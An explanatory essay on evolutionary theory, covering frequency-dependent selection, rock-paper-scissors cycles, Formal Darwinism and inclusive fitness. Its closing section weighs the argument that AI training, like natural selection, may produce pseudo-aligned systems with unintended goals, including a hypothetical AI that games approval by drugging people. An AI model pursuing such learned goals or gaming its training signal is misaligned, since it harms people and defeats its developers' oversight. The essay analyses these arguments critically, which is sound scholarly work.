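These yeast strains fail the transitivity test for an optimisation principle, because generation 1,000 can't invade the ancestor even though each strain can invade the one before it. But the population probably wouldn't cycle back to the ancestor, because a few ancestral cells introduced into the evolved population would make too little toxin to win. Circular or inconsistent rankings are therefore not enough to produce a cycle.

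Greig and Ono (2021) say in *Failure to progress* that these experiments confirm natural selection can sometimes reduce fitness. This is true if fitness means success against the original ancestor, but under the conditions at the time, each new strain was fitter than the one it replaced.

Buskirk and colleagues also tested 142 populations with the same ancestor. By generation 1,000, about half had lost some or all of their ability to kill, but only about a tenth had also lost their immunity to the ancestral toxin. The researchers worked out the full sequence of events in only one population.

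Buskirk and colleagues also question a famous result from 1983, when Paquin and Adams reported that yeast in a chemostat, a vessel with a constant supply of fresh food, had evolved to lose to its own ancestors. Paquin and Adams inferred that four favourable mutations had taken over one after another within 245 generations. Buskirk and colleagues reply that even the strongest mutation known in such conditions, with an advantage of about 30%, would need at least 150 generations to take over a population of that size, so four in a row would need at least 600. They think Paquin and Adams were comparing lineages that lived side by side. If so, Paquin and Adams still found a circular ranking, but not one between ancestors and descendants.

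### Lenski's long-term experiment

The standard example of steady improvement is the Long-Term Evolution Experiment, which Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve populations of *E. coli*. Each day, his laboratory moves a hundredth of each population into fresh glucose medium, where it grows about a hundredfold. This takes between six and seven generations, so the populations go through roughly 2,400 generations a year. Later generations generally outcompete the frozen ancestor, and their advantage has kept growing for tens of thousands of generations, though more slowly over time.

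These gains are evidence of progress against one fixed opponent in one fixed environment. Mean fitness, counted as offspring per cell, has hardly changed, because after each daily dilution the population always grows about a hundredfold before the food runs out. But the margin by which the evolved bacteria would beat the ancestor in direct competition has increased.

Even here, the bacteria don't simply evolve towards a fixed optimum. Several distinct lineages have coexisted for tens of thousands of generations. Looking for an explanation, Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, studied five favourable mutations from the experiment's early years. They put these mutations into the ancestor, singly and in pairs, and made the resulting strains compete from starting shares of about 1%, 20%, 80% and 99%. In about 80% of the pairings of strains,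 a strain's advantage depended on how common it was, usually shrinking as the strain spread.

Much of this effect comes from the food running out. Suppose the ancestor finishes the glucose in 8 hours and a mutant grows 10% faster. When the mutant is rare, it has 8 hours to build its lead. When nearly all the cells are mutants, they finish the glucose in about 7.3 hours, so the lead from one day's growth is about 9% smaller. The mutant still takes over, but more slowly. In Ascensao and colleagues' simulations, frequency dependence typically lengthened a mutant's takeover by hundreds of generations.

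In at least two pairings, each strain had the advantage when rare, so the two could coexist. A shortage of one food can't cause this, so the strains must have been affecting each other in some other way. Once lineages coexist like this, we can't predict which will spread by comparing each with the ancestor, because that depends on how common they are.

Ascensao and colleagues also report "non-transitive" fitness, but they use the term more loosely than Buskirk and colleagues do. They tried to predict the result of one contest from the difference between the results of two others, and the predictions were typically off by around 20% in either direction. A strain might beat another by more than predicted without any rock-paper-scissors cycle. Their results are strong evidence that frequency dependence is common in a simple laboratory environment, but only weak evidence about such cycles.

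### Testing predictions of a resting point

Biologists who expect a population to settle can calculate where and then check. The sex ratio is the classic case. As Svensson and Connallon explain, Fisher argued that parents who produce the rarer sex have an advantage, because every child has one mother and one father. In a population with 80 females and 20 males, the average male has four times as many offspring as the average female, so parents gain by having sons. The advantage disappears when the sexes are equally common.

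A ratio near one to one is weak support for Fisher's argument, because in many animals the sex chromosomes produce this ratio anyway. A version that W. D. Hamilton developed for animals that mate where they hatch gives a better test. If *n* mothers lay equal numbers of eggs in the same place, and their young mate only with each other, then the uninvadable share of sons in the simplest model is

(*n* − 1)/(2*n*).

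The predicted share of sons is 25% for two mothers, 33% for three and 45% for ten. A lone mother should have just enough sons to fertilise her daughters, since any more would only compete with their brothers. Some parasitic wasps do produce a larger share of sons when more females use the same host. The prediction is strong because it covers a whole series of cases, which nobody can fit by adjusting one number.

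A single number is much easier to fit. Okasha (2022), in *Function in the Light of Frequency-Dependent Selection*, discusses the Gouldian finch of northern Australia, in which aggressive red-headed birds and less aggressive black-headed ones persist at a ratio of about one to three. Biologists compare them to the hawks and doves of the Hawk-Dove game, where hawks fight over a resource worth *V*, a losing hawk suffers harm *C*, and doves give way. If *V* is less than *C*, hawks settle at a share of *V*/*C*. The observed ratio fits if the harm from losing a fight is four times the value of a nest hole. But any ratio would have fitted some value of *V*/*C*, so the match means little unless someone measures *V* and *C* separately. Black-headed birds can also raise larger broods, which the basic game leaves out.

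Models of feeding have the same difficulty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large insect gives a bird 10 units of energy and takes 5 seconds to eat, while a small one gives 2 units and takes 2 seconds. If the bird takes 3 seconds to find each large insect, it gains 10 units every 8 seconds, or 1.25 per second. Eating a small insect yields only 1 unit per second, so the bird should ignore every small insect it meets. If large insects take 10 seconds to find, eating only those yields 0.67 units per second, and the bird should eat both kinds. The model predicts an abrupt switch between the two diets when large insects take 5 seconds to find.

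If a bird still eats a fifth of the small insects it meets when large ones are plentiful, the prediction has failed. A biologist might then suppose that the bird can't always tell the sizes apart, add this to the model and get a good fit. Critics object that a biologist who can always add another constraint will never have to admit that the animal isn't optimising.

Adaptationists, who expect selection to produce good designs unless something prevents it, reply that this is how biologists discover constraints. The first model predicts what the bird would do if it saw perfectly, and the size and direction of the error suggest what to look for. This is a good reply if someone then tests for the constraint. They could measure the bird's eyesight in a separate experiment, or colour the small insects red and predict that the bird will now refuse them. If the new constraint only repairs the old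 prediction, the critics are right.

The lizard model includes both kinds of adjustment. DNA evidence supports replacing three gene variants with two, regardless of how well the new model fits the cycles. The extra 30% of blue males is an assumption that makes the model cycle at about the right speed, and it needs separate evidence.

### How common is cycling?

Experts have given opposite answers. In *The Developmental, Physiological, Neural and Genetical Causes and Consequences of Frequency-Dependent Selection* (2006), Sinervo and Calsbeek concluded that rock-paper-scissors dynamics are "common in nature". Twenty years later, Corl, Sinervo and colleagues wrote that examples in species other than the side-blotched lizard remain rare.

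They were partly counting different things. Sinervo and Calsbeek worked out payoffs for four mating systems, in lizards, damselflies, a small marine crustacean and a flowering plant, and found a circle of winners in three of them. But a population with a circle of winners can still settle. The damselfly payoffs are of the kind that leads to a stable mixture, as are those that Friedman and colleagues fitted to the lizards. It is stricter and more useful to count only the populations that biologists have observed cycling, and there are few of them.

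The lizard result led many biologists to look for the same pattern elsewhere, and some didn't find it. European wall lizards also come in three colours, but *No evidence for differential sociosexual behavior and space use* reports no matching differences in behaviour. In *Adaptive spread of a sexually selected syndrome eliminates an ancient color polymorphism*, Uller (2026) describes how a new white-throated form has disrupted a balance between those colours that had lasted about a million years. A population can therefore still change after its types have coexisted for a very long time.

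Other populations fluctuate without any known circle in which each type beats the next. *Evolution repeats itself in replicate long-term studies in the wild* covers striped, green and dark stick insects sampled between 1990 and 2023. The frequencies of the three forms rose and fell in much the same way in separate populations. The researchers attribute this to an advantage for rare types combined with other processes. An advantage for rare types can explain why a form recovers after a decline, and it needs only two forms.

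This evidence suggests that frequency dependence is widespread and that lasting rock-paper-scissors cycles are uncommon among the species biologists have studied. We can't infer from it what share of all species cycle, because biologists have looked mainly at animals with visible colour types, and a cycle in disease resistance or body chemistry would be much harder to notice.

Short studies also miss slow cycles. *Environment, but not genetic divergence, influences geographic variation in colour morph frequencies* found no significant change between the years sampled at two Australian gorges, but the lizards there live for about five years, so many of the same animals could have been present each time. If side-blotched lizards had cycled every 44 generations, as the three-variant model predicted, each cycle would have taken about 44 years. The 24-year census would have covered just over half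 a cycle, and one colour might have seemed to be slowly replacing another.

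## When a population settles, do its members maximise anything?

They often do, in the sense that each organism's behaviour is the best available reply to what the others are doing. It is harder to say what they maximise. When relatives live close together, this depends on how far offspring disperse, how strong selection is and which mutations can arise. An organism can behave like a maximiser without having any goal.

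### Best replies

When everyone in the Prisoner's Dilemma defects, a lone cooperator has no offspring. Each defector is therefore doing as well as it can given what the others do, even though they all do badly.

If a resident could have more offspring by behaving differently, and a mutation could produce that behaviour, the mutant would spread, so the population would not be uninvadable. Lehmann, Alger and Weibull (2015), in *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?*, prove an exact version of this argument for populations in which all offspring leave home and mix. In these populations, a strategy is uninvadable exactly when an individual who could choose any strategy, and wanted as many surviving descendants as possible, would choose it if everyone else were already using it. The result covers groups of any size and interactions of any complexity, but it assumes that offspring are copies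 of a single parent and that neighbours are unrelated.

### Formal Darwinism

Alan Grafen's Formal Darwinism project aims to justify treating organisms as maximisers without assuming such simple inheritance. As Birch explains, Grafen connects two pieces of mathematics. The first is the Price equation, here in a simplified form:

Δ*p* = Cov(*w*, *p*) / *W*.

An individual's *p* is any score that offspring inherit by averaging their parents' contributions, such as the fraction of its copies of a gene that are a particular variant. *w* is the individual's number of offspring, and *W* is the population average of *w*. The covariance between *w* and *p* is positive if individuals with high scores tend to have more offspring. For example, if half of an asexual population has a score of 1 and three offspring each, and the other half has a score of 0 and one offspring each, the covariance is 0.5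 and *W* is 2. The average score therefore rises by 0.5/2 = 0.25, from 0.5 to 0.75.

The second piece is an optimisation programme, which economists use to describe rational choice. It consists of a set of feasible options and a quantity to maximise. Grafen proved four links between the two pieces. If every individual has the best feasible trait, selection isn't changing any inherited score, and no feasible alternative would spread. The converse also holds. If all individuals fall equally short of the best trait, selection still isn't changing any score, but some feasible alternative would spread if it appeared. If individuals differ in how far they fall short, each gene's frequency changes in line with its covariance with the quantity being maximised.

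In Grafen's 2002 version, the quantity is an individual's own relative fitness, and the proof assumes that individuals don't affect each other. In 2006 he extended the links to social behaviour, using inclusive fitness instead. Frequency dependence, where an individual's success depends on what others do, has remained a difficulty. Birch describes Gardner and Welch's suggestion that biologists treat the behaviour of the rest of the population as part of each individual's environment. The best option may then change every generation, but this may be unavoidable under frequency dependence.

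Birch accepts the proofs but denies that they show organisms maximising fitness at equilibrium, because the state they describe and a stable equilibrium can each occur without the other. In the sickle-cell example, the population is stable while most people lack the fittest genotype. Conversely, if everyone had one sickle-cell copy, Grafen's conditions for an optimum would hold, but mating would bring back the other genotypes in the next generation. Grafen himself has pointed out such cases.

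The links also can't be used to predict where a population is heading, because they hold at every moment even while it cycles through rock, paper and scissors. A biologist who wants to use them to predict that animals will be well adapted therefore needs another reason to expect the population to settle, and to settle in a state where they are.

### The streetcar argument

Hammerstein (1996), in *Darwinian adaptation, population genetics and the streetcar theory of evolution*, offers such a reason for cases like sickle-cell anaemia. On this view, an evolving population is like a streetcar that makes temporary stops before its last one. Where it stops temporarily depends on genetic details, such as which variants exist. But if a population has stopped short of the best available trait, any new mutation that gets round the genetic obstacle can spread. At the last stop, no such mutation is left,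 and each organism's behaviour is a best reply to the others'.

With the invented fitnesses used earlier, the sickle-cell population settles at a mean fitness of 0.911. Now suppose a mutation produces a third variant that protects against malaria without causing anaemia, so that everyone who carries it has a fitness of 1.0. While it is rare, the variant becomes about 10% more common every generation, and it can eventually replace both of the old ones.

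The population may have to wait a long time for this mutation. If it occurs once in 100 million births and there are 10,000 births per generation, it appears about once every 10,000 generations. A new mutant with a 10% advantage still dies out by chance about five times in six, so the average wait for one that survives is about 60,000 generations. At 25 years per generation, that is 1.5 million years, and malaria would have to remain a threat throughout.

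Birch makes this objection in general terms. The streetcar argument supports as-if maximisation only if the environment stays the same for long enough and the genes behind the trait are flexible enough, and no theorem can establish either condition. He cites Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman, who expect a species in a newly colonised habitat to be near a temporary stop. A larger population or a higher mutation rate would greatly shorten the wait there, so the argument is much stronger for bacteria than for elephants.

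Birch suggests that biologists stop looking for a principle that holds everywhere and work backwards from particular cases. If a trait turns out to be close to the best feasible one, then the conditions for maximisation probably held while it evolved, and biologists can look for independent evidence of what those conditions were. This is a sensible use of the theory, although it means giving up on predicting which organisms will behave like maximisers.

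### What a lineage maximises

When relatives live near each other, it is hard to say what an individual is maximising, even with no genetic obstacles. Lehmann and colleagues study this in a model with infinitely many identical patches, each with room for exactly *N* adults. Adults interact with their neighbours and reproduce asexually. Some offspring stay, so neighbours are often related, and the others each move to a random patch. All offspring compete for the places of adults that have died.

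An individual's personal fitness in this model is its expected number of surviving descendants after one round, including itself if it survives. The average is always 1, since the population can't grow. The first mutant's personal fitness doesn't determine whether the mutation will spread. Suppose the first mutant on a patch has a personal fitness of 0.9. In the second round it has two descendants there with a fitness of 1.2 each, and in the third it has one with a fitness of 1.0. Then the local line dies out. The average over these four individuals is 1.075. If this history is typical, the mutation spreads, although the first mutant did worse than its neighbours.

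Lehmann and colleagues call this average lineage fitness. They prove that a strategy is uninvadable exactly when no mutant has a higher lineage fitness than the residents. So at the level of genes, lineage fitness is at a maximum. But an individual couldn't be choosing to maximise it, because it averages over relatives who live at different times among different neighbours. The question is whether individuals behave as if they were maximising some other function, one that depends only on what they and others are doing now.

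They test two natural candidates.

- *Weighted fitness*: an individual's own fitness plus the fitness of its neighbours, multiplied by relatedness. This is how textbooks often describe inclusive fitness.
- *Copied behaviour*: the fitness an individual would have on average if some of its neighbours did the same as it does, with the probabilities that relatedness implies.

Both candidates get small changes right. At an uninvadable strategy, a tiny change in behaviour brings no first-order gain or loss:

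*w*₁ + *r*(*N* − 1)*w*ₙ = 0.

Here *w*₁ is the effect of an individual's own change on its fitness, *w*ₙ is the effect of the same change by one neighbour, and *r* is relatedness. An individual maximising either candidate would also satisfy this equation. But the equation holds at a local minimum as well as at a local maximum, and a strategy can be a local maximum of one of the candidates and a local minimum of lineage fitness, or the reverse.

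One reason is that weighted fitness is calculated as if a single individual changed its behaviour while its neighbours carried on as before. But a mutation also changes the behaviour of relatives who carry it, which matters if, for example, helping is worth more when the neighbour helps too. The copied-behaviour candidate accounts for this. The other problem, which neither candidate solves, is that behaviour affects relatedness itself. A mutant that helps its neighbours survive may leave more relatives on its patch than a resident would, but both candidates use the relatedness found among residents.

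In a two-player example where few offspring disperse, Lehmann and colleagues find that for some payoffs the uninvadable strategy isn't one that an individual maximising weighted fitness would choose, and that for others such an individual would choose a strategy that mutants can invade. They conclude that no simple and general goal function emerges. A sum with fixed weights generally fails because the correct weights depend on the behaviour that is evolving, though this doesn't rule out every possible function.

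### A goal function for weak selection

The difficulty disappears if behaviour has only a small effect on reproduction. Relatedness is then almost the same for mutants and residents, so the weights are fixed. Under weak selection, Lehmann and colleagues find a function whose best replies are exactly the uninvadable strategies, whatever game the neighbours are playing. For two individuals per patch, it is

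*u* = (1 − *λ*)(1 − *r*) π(*y*, *x*) + (1 − *λ*)*r* π(*y*, *y*) + *λ*(1 − *r*)[π(*y*, *x*) − π(*x*, *y*)].

The individual plays *y*, its neighbour plays *x*, and π(*y*, *x*) is the individual's material payoff, such as food. The number *λ* measures how much of the competition for breeding places is local.

The first term is selfishness, the individual's own payoff. The second is the payoff that each would get if both behaved as the individual does. Lehmann and colleagues call this Kantian morality, after Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act only in ways they could want everyone to act. Related neighbours often behave alike because they often carry the same genes, so no moral thinking is involved. The third term is local rivalry, the individual's payoff minus its neighbour's. It matters because a well-fed neighbour's offspring compete with the individual's own for places on the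 patch.

Suppose that half of all offspring disperse and that one randomly chosen adult per patch dies in each round. Then *r* is 1/3 and *λ* is 1/7, which gives the three terms weights of about 0.57, 0.29 and 0.10. Now suppose an individual gives up 1 unit of food so that its neighbour gains 6, in a population where nobody else gives. Its own payoff is −1. If both gave, each would get 5. Its payoff minus its neighbour's is −7. The weighted sum is −0.57 + 1.43 − 0.67, or about +0.19, so selection favours giving. If the neighbour gained only 4, the sum would be about −0.19, and selection would not favour giving.

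The break-even gain is 5 units for each unit given up. Based on relatedness alone it would be 3, so local competition makes generosity considerably harder to evolve. When hardly any offspring disperse, neighbours are nearly always close relatives, but the break-even gain is still about 3 because nearly all the competition is between those relatives.

The result assumes that the behaviour affects either births or survival, but not both, and that it doesn't affect dispersal. It also assumes asexual inheritance and identical patches. Lehmann and colleagues conjecture that the same three ingredients would appear in more realistic populations. The function isn't unique, because any transformation of it that keeps the options in the same order fits the behaviour equally well.

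They also describe a case in which the weights are fixed even when selection is strong. If siblings interact before they disperse, their relatedness depends on the family, not on how they behave. Selection then favours behaviour that maximises *r* π(*y*, *y*) + (1 − *r*) π(*y*, *x*), which has the selfish and Kantian terms but no rivalry term.

### A defence of inclusive fitness

Fromhage and Jennions (2018), in *The Strategic Reference Gene*, argue that organisms do evolve to maximise inclusive fitness, as long as biologists define it correctly. Hamilton's definition excludes any offspring that an individual has because of help from others, so that the same help isn't counted twice. This works for tracking how a gene spreads, but it ranks an animal's options oddly. Suppose a breeding female raises six young with her sister's help, and neither could raise any alone. On Hamilton's definition,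 the breeder scores 0 because all six depended on her sister's help. The helper scores 3, which is the six young multiplied by the relatedness between full sisters, one half. Helping therefore seems better than breeding, even though there would be no young to raise if every female helped instead of breeding.

Fromhage and Jennions instead use what they call the folk definition. It counts all of an individual's own offspring, plus the individual's effect on how many offspring its relatives have, weighted by relatedness. The breeder now scores 6 and the helper 3.

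They claim only that, at a given time and among given neighbours, organisms tend to have traits that score higher on this quantity than the feasible alternatives, not that the quantity rises as a population evolves. A population could therefore evolve towards universal defection, leaving its members worse off, while their behaviour fit the folk definition throughout.

Their main argument is that, in the long run, an organism should look designed to propagate a typical gene in its genome. A gene can sometimes spread by harming the organism's ability to pass on its other genes, for example by reducing the total number of sperm while getting into more than half of those that remain. Selection then favours mutations elsewhere in the genome that suppress that gene. Traits that benefit most of the genes, by contrast, tend to accumulate improvements from many of them.

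A small example shows how to reconcile this result with the failure of weighted fitness in the patch model, which it seems to contradict. In each pair of siblings, who have a relatedness of one half, each sibling can help or not. The numbers are changes in offspring count, and two helpers interfere with each other.

| | Sibling helps | Sibling doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Individual helps | 0 | −1 |
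| Individual doesn't help | +4 | 0 |

A rare gene that always makes its carriers help can fail even when the folk score favours helping. In a population without helpers, one individual that helped would lose 1 offspring and give its sibling 4, for a folk score of −1 + ½ × 4 = +1. But half of the gene's carriers have a sibling that also carries it, so both help and gain nothing. The other half lose 1 offspring each, so carriers average −½.

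Fromhage and Jennions point out that this depends on the gene *always* being expressed. A gene that makes its carriers help only occasionally would almost never cause both siblings to help at once. It would spread, because each act of help would add more copies of the gene than it lost. In this example, evolution ends with each individual helping about 22% of the time, and no mutant that helps more or less often can invade. The folk score of helping then equals that of not helping. The disagreement with Lehmann and colleagues therefore depends largely on which mutations are available. If genes can only switch helping fully on or off, individuals may be stuck with behaviour that doesn't maximise the folk score. In Fromhage and Jennions's simulations, populations with more flexible genes come closer to the maximum.

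They concede that maximising the folk score isn't enough to make a population stable. Suppose that helping alone costs 1 and gives the sibling only 1, but if both siblings help, each gains 4. In a population where nobody helps, an individual that helped would score −½, so not helping maximises the folk score. But a gene that always makes its carriers help would average ½ × 4 − ½ × 1 = 1.5, and would invade.

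The argument about flexible genes is plausible, since many behaviours depend on circumstances. But like the streetcar argument, it concerns the long run. The right mutations need time to appear, and Birch's point about stable environments applies here too, so a species whose habitat changed recently may not have reached the state the argument describes.

### From as-if goals to real ones

An organism can behave like a maximiser without a goal inside it, as the swimming bacterium does. Lehmann and colleagues begin their paper with a remark by Richard Dawkins that makes the same point.

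Their model makes the same point by specifying the mechanism behind behaviour. Each animal has an internal state, a rule for updating it and a rule for turning it into action. In one example, each partner gives a fixed amount plus a fraction of whatever the other gave last time. If the fixed amount is 1 and the fraction is one half, gifts rise from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 and approach 2. If the payoff per round is four times the product of the two gifts minus three times the square of one's own, the uninvadable fraction in a fully mixing population is one half. A biologist can say that each animal behaves as if it had chosen the best fraction, although the animal only has to remember one number.

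Mutants also cannot invade a population whose members return exactly half of what they receive, but evolution moves nearby populations away from that strategy. If residents return slightly less than half, mutants that return even less do better.

Evolutionary psychologists often say that organisms execute adaptations rather than maximise fitness. An adaptation is a mechanism that spread because its effects helped ancestors to reproduce. The organism does what the mechanism makes it do, whether or not this still helps it reproduce. A reed warbler, for example, feeds gaping mouths in its nest. These usually belong to its own young, but the bird will also feed a cuckoo chick that has pushed them out. A more familiar example is human contraception, which lets people have sex without reproducing.

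This thesis is compatible with as-if maximisation, because the thesis concerns the mechanism and as-if maximisation concerns its results in the environment where it evolved. When the environment changes, the mechanism may no longer produce those results. Even then, a failure to maximise is hard to interpret. If warblers often mistook their own chicks for cuckoos, a bird that rejected suspicious chicks might lose more offspring than one that fed every chick. Feeding every chick could then be the best available rule, so a warbler feeding a cuckoo wouldn't show that the rule had become outdated.

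An animal that executes adaptations can also have goals. A rat's ability to predict where a route leads and to value the outcome is an adaptation, and the goals it serves may be food, warmth or safety. We should expect goals like these rather than fitness, because an animal can notice that it is hungry but can't observe lineage fitness, which is an average over generations.

Lehmann and colleagues treat the evolution of such goals as a separate question. In animals with sophisticated cognition, selection may act on what the animal values, while the animal chooses its own actions. They conjecture that, under weak selection, their three-part function would be an uninvadable goal if individuals couldn't recognise what others valued. The conjecture is about which goals would resist replacement in animals able to have them, so even if it is right, it gives no reason to think that all organisms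 have goals.

### Choices that look inconsistent

If animals maximised something, one might expect their choices to be consistent. An animal that prefers B to A and C to B should also prefer C to A. In 2007, Houston, McNamara and Steer studied how natural selection can produce choices that look inconsistent. An example with invented numbers shows one way this can happen.

An animal must find a meal within two days and avoid being eaten. Only two of three feeding sites, A, B and C, are available to it, and they are the same two on both days. Site A has no predators but offers only a 25% chance of a meal each day. At B and C, predators kill a fifth of visitors each day. Survivors have a 60% chance of a meal at B and a 90% chance at C. Once fed, the animal spends any remaining day at the safer of the two available sites.

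| Sites available | Survival if it starts at the first | Survival if it starts at the second | Better start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 61% | 63% | B |
| B and C | 61% | 63% | C |
| A and C | 79% | 78% | A |

The best first choices form a cycle. The animal should choose C over B, because C is better in every respect, but it should also choose B over A and A over C. This happens because the site it doesn't choose today is its fallback for tomorrow. If the fallback is C, the animal should look for food at A first, where it is safe. B is a poorer fallback, so the animal should go there at once and have two chances to find food. An observer who recorded only the first choices would think that the animal had no consistent preferences, although its two-day strategy maximises survival.

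The animal could behave this way without calculating any of this, by following three inherited rules, one for each pair of sites. An experimenter could distinguish the rules from a goal by offering A and C but closing both after one day, so that the animal had only that day to find its meal. Its chance of surviving would then be 72% at C and 25% at A. An animal with only the inherited rules would still go to A, while one that represented survival as a goal, and understood that the sites were about to close, would go to C.

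## How is evolution used to predict what trained AI systems will want?

Some writers on AI safety treat human evolution as a precedent for AI training. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but the people it produced want things like food, comfort and sex, and many of them use contraception. By analogy, engineers who train an AI system to be helpful might end up with one that wants something else.

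Writers draw both a weak and a strong conclusion from human evolution. The weak conclusion is that selecting for something *can* produce a creature that doesn't want it. The strong conclusion is that training will *usually* produce AI systems that don't want what they were selected for, and that this will become apparent as they become more capable. Human evolution supports the weak conclusion fairly well, but gives much less support to the strong one, which also needs premises about training that can't come from biology.

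### The argument in numbered steps

In an early version of the argument, *Thou Art Godshatter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines beings who care only about inclusive fitness. They would eat because they had worked out that reproduction requires food, not because they liked the taste. They wouldn't bother with sex that involved birth control. Women past childbearing age would look after their grandchildren until the women became a net burden, then kill themselves. People are nothing like this, although selection might seem to favour such single-mindedness.

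Later writers extended the point to AI. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues used evolution to illustrate how an internal optimiser can end up with its own goal. Nate Soares added a prediction about growing capability in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). In 2025, Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Soares, its president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) outlines the book's reasoning. The combined argument runs as follows.

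1. Natural selection favoured human ancestors with higher inclusive fitness.
2. It produced brains that search among options for those that serve goals represented inside them.
3. Inclusive fitness isn't one of those goals. They are things like sweet food and sex, which went along with fitness in the environment where people evolved.
4. When people gained the technology to pursue these goals in new ways, the goals and fitness came apart.
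5. Training resembles natural selection in the ways that matter. It shapes a system through its outward behaviour and doesn't write the training objective into the system as a goal.
6. *Weak conclusion:* training can therefore produce an internal optimiser whose learned objective differs from the training objective.
7. Many different goals would lead to good behaviour during training, but very few of them would still lead to good results if the system could reshape its surroundings.
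8. AI systems will become capable enough to do so.
9. *Strong conclusion:* training will therefore usually produce a system whose goals differ from those its developers intended, and the difference will show as the system becomes more capable.

Hubinger and colleagues point out that people don't generally care how common their gene variants are in the population. Some people decide not to have children. Because people plan, they can also pursue their own purposes in ways that evolution never tested, such as by building computers.

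The book's main example of goals diverging from fitness is sucralose. Early humans who sought out energy-rich food were more likely to survive, but selection produced a liking for sweetness, not a desire for calories. People later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares makes the same point with Oreos and Doritos. He says that a small difference between what our ancestors pursued and what was good for them became large after what he calls a technological upgrade.

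Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers are in a similar position. Developers can't directly give a system the wish to be helpful, so they train it on outward signs of helpfulness, such as people's approval of its outputs. A system with more power than it had in training might discover that drugging people gets it more expressions of happiness.

The weak conclusion is plausible even without biology. Hubinger and colleagues imagine training a system to find its way through mazes, with a reward for reaching a door. The doors in every training maze happen to be red, so a system that wants to reach doors would earn the same reward as one that wants to reach red things. If the developers then put each system in a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the first would go to a door and the second to a red object, with equal skill. Hubinger and colleagues call the second system pseudo-aligned,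 meaning that its goal agrees with the training objective in training but not in all other conditions.

Unlike the maze, which is hypothetical, human evolution is an actual case in which a selection process produced capable planners with goals of their own. This single case shows that such an outcome is possible, but not how often it happens.

### From "can" to "usually"

Soares expects that AI systems will at some point start working very well in areas far outside their training, including ones that let them reshape the world as humans do and chimpanzees don't. He calls this a "sharp left turn". He thinks their alignment (the match between their goals and what their developers intended) will predictably fail to carry over to these areas. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he says he is summarising this view rather than arguing for it.

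According to AI Frontiers, Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that a chaotic training process could produce a huge variety of internal drives, and that only a tiny fraction of these would fit with human flourishing in all circumstances. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson, 2025) paraphrases the argument as saying that knowing a mind was produced by selection or training "tells you little about what it will want" outside the conditions that shaped it.

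If we really know little, however, we can't be confident that the result will be bad without assuming something about how likely training is to produce each goal. Suppose that 1,000 different goals would all lead to good behaviour in training, and that the developers intended only one of them. If training is equally likely to produce each goal, the chance of getting the intended one is 0.1%. But if training is 1,000 times as likely to produce the intended goal as any other, the chance is about 50%. These numbers are invented, but they show that we can't work out the chance of getting the intended goal just by counting the alternatives. We also need to know which goals training favours, and we can't learn that from the example of human evolution.

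Some of the book's biological examples support less than they seem to. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the peacock's tail as a trait that would have been hard to predict, because it makes the bird easier for predators to see and catch. But the tail also helps peacocks attract mates, so selection didn't produce something contrary to what it favoured. The tail is still a good example of how hard it is to foresee what selection will produce.

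The strong conclusion also depends on how large the gap is. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares separates two claims that he thinks people confuse. The first, which he hopes is uncontroversial, is that people don't literally optimise for inclusive fitness and regularly trade it off against other things. The second, which he accepts is more open to argument, is that the future would not be particularly good if an AI system's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness. Someone could agree with everything he says about people and still think that a system which cared about human welfare as one goal among several would treat us quite well.

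A forum review of the debate, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, describes a more optimistic argument. If a system is robustly motivated to be obedient or helpful, that motivation can guide it in a wide range of new situations, so its good intentions would carry over along with its abilities. Pessimists question whether the system has that motivation, since a different one might have produced its good behaviour in training. The review attributes part of the disagreement to how much supervision each side expects AI systems to have, and its author ends up mostly pessimistic. Both sides can accept the maze example and still disagree about how often training produces a red-seeker and whether anyone would notice in time.

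### Do people still maximise their descendants?

Yudkowsky has written that people departed from fitness only after a very fast burst of new technology, including contraception, and not as soon as they invented farming. Sotala doubts this history in *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*. He argues that people limited family size long before modern contraception, and cites accounts of infanticide from *The Anthropology of Childhood*. The Ache, foragers in Paraguay, disposed of about a fifth of their children. The Tapirapé of central Brazil allowed three children per family. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, researchers recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births.

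In Sotala's view, evolution gave people desires to have sex, to have children and to look after them. People also want many other things, and their circumstances affect how they weigh these desires against each other. Foragers have small families because children are a burden to people who are always on the move, while farmers have larger ones because children can work. Sotala also draws on Hanson's suggestion that wealth is making modern people more like foragers. If so, people in rich countries may be having small families because the same desires still work as they always have.

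This evidence doesn't show that foragers were failing to maximise their descendants. Small families are evidence of such a failure only if larger ones would have left more descendants. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 80% of children survive to adulthood in a family of three, but only 40% do in a family of five. The smaller family then leaves 2.4 surviving children on average, and the larger one leaves two.

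That explanation is much harder to apply to rich countries today, where nearly all children survive. If a couple has two children who each have two of their own, they have four grandchildren. A couple with four children would have fewer grandchildren than that only if those children averaged fewer than one child each. Having more brothers and sisters might leave a child with less education or inheritance, but the loss would have to be enormous to cancel the advantage. Its effects could also take more than one generation to show, so a proper test would count great-grandchildren as well.

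Sotala cites a 2022 study in which 78% of people polled either had children or wanted them. He is right that this counts against the simple story that people only ever wanted sex and had children by accident. But wanting children is different from wanting as many descendants as possible. Most people who want children stop well below the number they could raise, because they also want other things.

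Sotala describes this as people staying loyal to the desires that evolution gave them. A forum user who replied to his post, leogao, agrees that people still have these desires and thinks the argument never required otherwise. The desires reliably led to surviving children in the environment where people evolved, but in modern conditions they lead to fewer and fewer children. This answers Sotala's point about loyalty, since the weak conclusion requires only a difference between what people want and what selection favours, however old those desires are.

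### Humans as an evolutionary success

There are about eight billion people, which is evidence against the view that human intelligence was a disaster in evolutionary terms. Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, argues that it was a spectacular success. He takes evolution's objective to be something like the number of copies of the genes that define a species, and estimates that humans score more than 10,000 times as high on this measure as a typical great ape species. He thinks critics who object that people don't consciously pursue fitness are focusing on a detail of the design and ignoring how well it performed.

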